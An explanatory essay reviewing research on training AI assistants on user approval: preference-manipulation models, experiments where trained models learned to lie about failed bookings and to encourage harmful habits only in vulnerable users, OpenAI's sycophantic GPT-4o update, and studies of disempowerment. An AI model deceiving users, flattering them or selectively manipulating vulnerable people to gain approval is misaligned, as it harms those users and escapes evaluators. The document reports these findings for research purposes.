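|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Reassure | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Persuade | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

The "during" column scores each evening by the preferences she has when it begins, so its first number always matches the one in the "before" column. The comparison scores highest by her original preferences. Reassurance scores highest by her preferences during the conversations, because by the second evening she likes it. Persuasion scores highest by her final preferences, because once the nurse has been persuaded, she is glad of it.

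Relying on a user's original preferences can stop her from changing her mind for good reasons, even though it seems the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and goes on encouraging them. Relying on original preferences can also change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant motivates a man to become a poet because that is his greatest ambition, and he then hates life as a poet.

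Scoring each moment by her preferences at the time gives the assistant a reason to make her easier to please. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores -100 because he doesn't want it, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, converting him is the best plan. If every step is scored by his final preferences, converting him is best even over a single step, because his original objection doesn't count.

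Carroll and colleagues consider five other rules, which also have problems:

| Rule | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences she would have developed without the assistant | It can't help her improve on them, and serving them may still change her, as with the poet |
| Use her preferences at each moment, but forbid any change to how they would have developed | Often the assistant can do nothing |
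| Look only one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once remains, and the assistant is less capable |
| Choose one set of preferences as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still lead her away from it |
| Act only in ways that every version of her would find at least as good as having no assistant | Often the assistant can do nothing |

The last rule, one of the paper's own proposals, allows only influence that every version of the person would welcome. But if the assistant had persuaded the nurse to leave her job, she might think a balanced comparison would have been worse than no help, because it would have kept her there. The comparison would then break the rule too.

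The numbers don't determine which rule is right. The row for persuasion could also describe a piano teacher whose pupil hates scales at first and is grateful years later, and most people would think that influence was fine. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind the conspiracy example while keeping its mathematics the same. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

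The examples are tiny and assume that the designer knows exactly how a person's preferences will change. They show that each rule can fail, but not how often. But developers already use some of these rules without saying so. A recommender system trained on clicks uses a person's preferences at each moment. Standard RLHF is closer to using the person's final preferences, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

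### What an assistant learns from exploitable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on approval does when some users reward bad behaviour. They started with a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training. The process had four steps:

1. The assistant talks to thousands of simulated users, for one or two exchanges each.
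2. Another language model, playing the user, rates the assistant's replies.
3. The researchers label the conversations with especially good ratings as thumbs-up and those with especially bad ratings as thumbs-down.
4. They train the assistant on these labels with a method called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs. Then they repeat the process with the new version.

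In one setting, users wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage them. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when someone asked whether to try something harmful, and to agree with even extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

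Every user in those runs gave feedback that an assistant could exploit, which isn't realistic for therapy, so the therapy experiment was repeated with only 2% of users vulnerable in this way. The backgrounds written for these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent. The assistant learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging harmful habits in the vulnerable users and giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also do this when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility.

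An example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable and give sound advice an average rating of 0.3 and harmful encouragement 0.9. The other 980 give them 0.8 and 0.1. The total ratings are:

- sound advice for everyone: 20 × 0.3 + 980 × 0.8 = 790
- encouragement for everyone: 20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.1 = 116
- encouragement for the vulnerable users only: 20 × 0.9 + 980 × 0.8 = 802

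An assistant that can't tell users apart does best by giving everyone sound advice. If it can tell them apart, harming the 20 raises its average rating by 1.5%, and a developer who looked only at that average would see an improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, although they improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

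The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the assistant trained on them. The team tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but the assistant still learned to behave badly from the borderline conversations that remained.

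Standard tests would have missed much of this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, and the version that targeted 2% of users was indistinguishable from the original. When a model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers designed the vulnerable ones to reward harm. The results therefore show how training responds to such people, but not how many there are. The researchers also trained the assistant mainly on approval, whereas companies combine approval with other signals.

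### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' ratings to its training for an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

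OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.7 and 0.8. If users' ratings have a weight of w, the candid reply scores higher as long as:

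0.3 × (1 − w) > 0.1 × w

Adding users' ratings narrows the gap between candor and flattery, but the model still does best by being candid until w reaches 75%. Above that, it does best by flattering users. OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used, but this shows how changes that look harmless separately could together make flattery the better strategy.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. The trial with users was partly circular, because it used approval to check a model the company had trained to win approval.

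The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It did not report whether the update changed anyone's beliefs or decisions.

### How agreeable advice affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how agreeable advice affects the people who get it. To see how common such advice was, they first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged every writer to be at fault, but the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of the posts, on average.

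They then ran two experiments, with about 800 people in each. In one, people read about a conflict and imagined it was theirs. In the other, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one, and set the sycophantic model to endorse people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

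In the live conversations, people who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Yet they rated the model's answers 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The first two effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at 62% and 28%. These effects hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they don't seem limited to a small group of vulnerable people.

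The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may help explain the results. For example, a nurse who complains about her manager might hear that her frustration is justified, but not that the manager has been covering two wards.

This is the best evidence here that the same replies can both change people's judgment and earn their approval, because the researchers randomly assigned real people to the models. But everyone talked to or read advice from an AI model, so the difference could come partly from the other model making people more self-critical. Some people may also have been in the right in their conflicts. And the experiments measured what people intended to do just after one conversation, not whether they later apologised or how long the effect lasted.

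### Scoring assistants on how they treat user agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested how well assistants support agency, which they define as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They chose six behaviours and tested 25 models on 500 simulated messages for each:

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
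|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as liking palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on its answer | 39.2% |
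| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, for example, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the messages, and another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault. On the learning test, for example, it loses seven points for giving the final answer and four for not asking guiding questions.

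The models' strengths varied. Anthropic's models did best overall, averaging 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8% for xAI's, but they did worst at respecting unusual values, at 25.1%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, far above most older models. But newer models weren't always better. On social boundaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5%, while the newer Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

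The researchers also had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the automated grader's agreement with the average person was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The grader is therefore reasonably close to the typical view, but people disagree a lot about what supports agency.

Some of the scoring rules are debatable. If the nurse is exhausted and asks the assistant to choose between two jobs, it loses points for ending its reply with a recommendation, even if it explains the trade-offs first. She might find the recommendation useful and still make up her own mind. Someone who knows their request is vague may also prefer a good guess to a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users will prefer assistants with lower scores, and they warn developers not to train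 models to maximise the scores.

HumanAgencyBench can't show whether training on users' approval caused the low scores, because it doesn't vary how the models were trained. It also scores only single replies and doesn't measure their effects on people. The newest models it covers date from 2025, and scores changed sharply between versions, so they may not apply to the assistants of late 2026.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

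In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions looked for effects on users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, about 60% of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", which can take three forms. An assistant that confirms a user's delusion could distort their beliefs. One that decides whether the user's partner is a bad person could replace the user's value judgments with its own, and one that writes all the user's messages to that partner could lead them to act in ways they wouldn't have chosen. One Claude model filtered out conversations where these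 risks weren't relevant, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Even these low rates would affect many people, since a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

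The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, usually by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. They commonly complained that the message "wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret something don't always return to tell the assistant.

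To see whether users liked such conversations, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and this held across topics. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when users had acted or made judgments against their own values.

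This difference suggests that approval ratings can reflect harm that people notice before they rate. But the difference partly results from the method, because the researchers often identified actions against someone's values by looking for expressions of regret. People who adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, so they had no reason to give a bad rating.

The comparison also can't show that people liked these conversations because of the disempowerment. A rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to her. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of changes in the models, changes in who gave ratings, or users becoming more willing to share personal problems.

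Their definition leaves out some losses that matter to the nurse. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if she needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. The researchers compare other losses to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once GPS exists. She isn't disempowered under this definition if she can no longer write an application but always has an assistant that expresses her views faithfully. HumanAgencyBench's learning test counts a similar kind of dependence as a problem.

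### Is approval a poor signal for agency?

Approval is a poor training signal for agency only if people approve of replies that reduce their agency and training on that approval produces more such replies. There is good evidence that people sometimes approve of these replies. Cheng and colleagues found this in a randomised experiment, and the Claude ratings suggest it also happens in ordinary use.

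The evidence that training then makes things worse is less complete. Williams and colleagues show this effect clearly, but only with simulated users. OpenAI's update involved real ratings, but the company changed several things at once.

An experiment in *Who's in Charge?* gives a more reassuring result. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model (also called a reward model), trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the best reply from larger and larger samples. If the model rewarded disempowerment, picking the best of 32 replies should have produced more of it than picking one at random, but the rate hardly changed. Such a model seems safer than raw user ratings, though it didn't reduce disempowerment.

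None of these studies tested whether training on approval changes what people later approve of, because none followed the same users while a developer trained a model on their ratings. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation can change someone's judgment and make them more willing to return. A cycle in which the model and its users keep changing each other might begin this way, but whether it continues is unknown.

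Users' approval also contains a lot of useful information. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user is the best judge of whether she likes the format of a table. Her approval is less reliable when the reply also affects how she judges it, as when she asks whether she was right to argue with her manager.

Training on the judgments of paid raters instead of users avoids some of this. Williams and colleagues point out that an assistant usually knows nothing about the rater judging its reply, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. But the rater knows nothing about the nurse, which is why researchers wanted to learn from users.

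A defender of training on approval could also say that people who like being told what to do are exercising their agency when they delegate. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and that deferring isn't always harmful. A developer who ignores those ratings is deciding that users shouldn't get what they want. That decision is easier to justify when the assistant has misled users than when they are tired of making decisions.

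### Asking later, asking better and limiting influence

One reply is to keep using approval but collect it later. OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. If the nurse regrets sending an angry message that the assistant wrote, a rating the following week would show it, but one given that evening might not.

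But waiting longer doesn't always help. Carroll and colleagues explain that a longer period can reveal the delayed downsides of influence, as when misleading headlines win clicks but gradually make people distrust a website. It also gives influence more time to increase the assistant's reward. Suppose changing someone's tastes loses the assistant 10 points at first, then gains it one extra point a week. After four weeks it is down 6 points, but after a year it is up 42. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences. If the average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the plan with the highest reward over a long enough period is to change the person.

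Later ratings also miss cases where people never realise that the assistant misled them. Someone who still believes a false theory a month later will approve of the assistant that confirmed it.

A related idea is to ask users to rate the assistant after they have reflected. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that assistants could check in with users periodically, and that training could consider how things turn out for them. A check-in might ask the nurse whether she is still glad she applied for the manager's post and whether the decision felt like hers. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that developers could also show users the other side of a conflict before asking them to rate the advice. If the nurse's rating falls sharply once she has considered her manager's position, her original approval depended partly on what the assistant left out.

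Someone would still have to choose what people see before they reflect, and that choice can influence them too. The assistant would be poorly suited to making it if its reward depends on their answers. Reflection also takes effort, so the people who agree to it may differ from those who most need it.

Developers could instead limit how much an assistant may influence people, even when they approve of the influence. To apply such a limit, developers would need to know how someone's preferences would have changed without the assistant. They can't observe this for any one user, but they could estimate it for a group by randomly giving some people a different assistant, or none, and comparing the groups' preferences several weeks later. A strict limit would prevent manipulation, but it would also stop an AI tutor from getting a student interested in maths.

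It might work better to let people decide which kinds of influence they want. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore this and order fast food. Her first request is a preference about how the assistant should treat her future preferences, which their model can't express directly. They suggest extending the model to let a person also judge changes in her own preferences. The nurse could then tell the assistant that she is happy for it to challenge her view of her manager but doesn't want it to talk her into a new job. The difficulty remains, because she may change her mind about these limits too, as Alice did.
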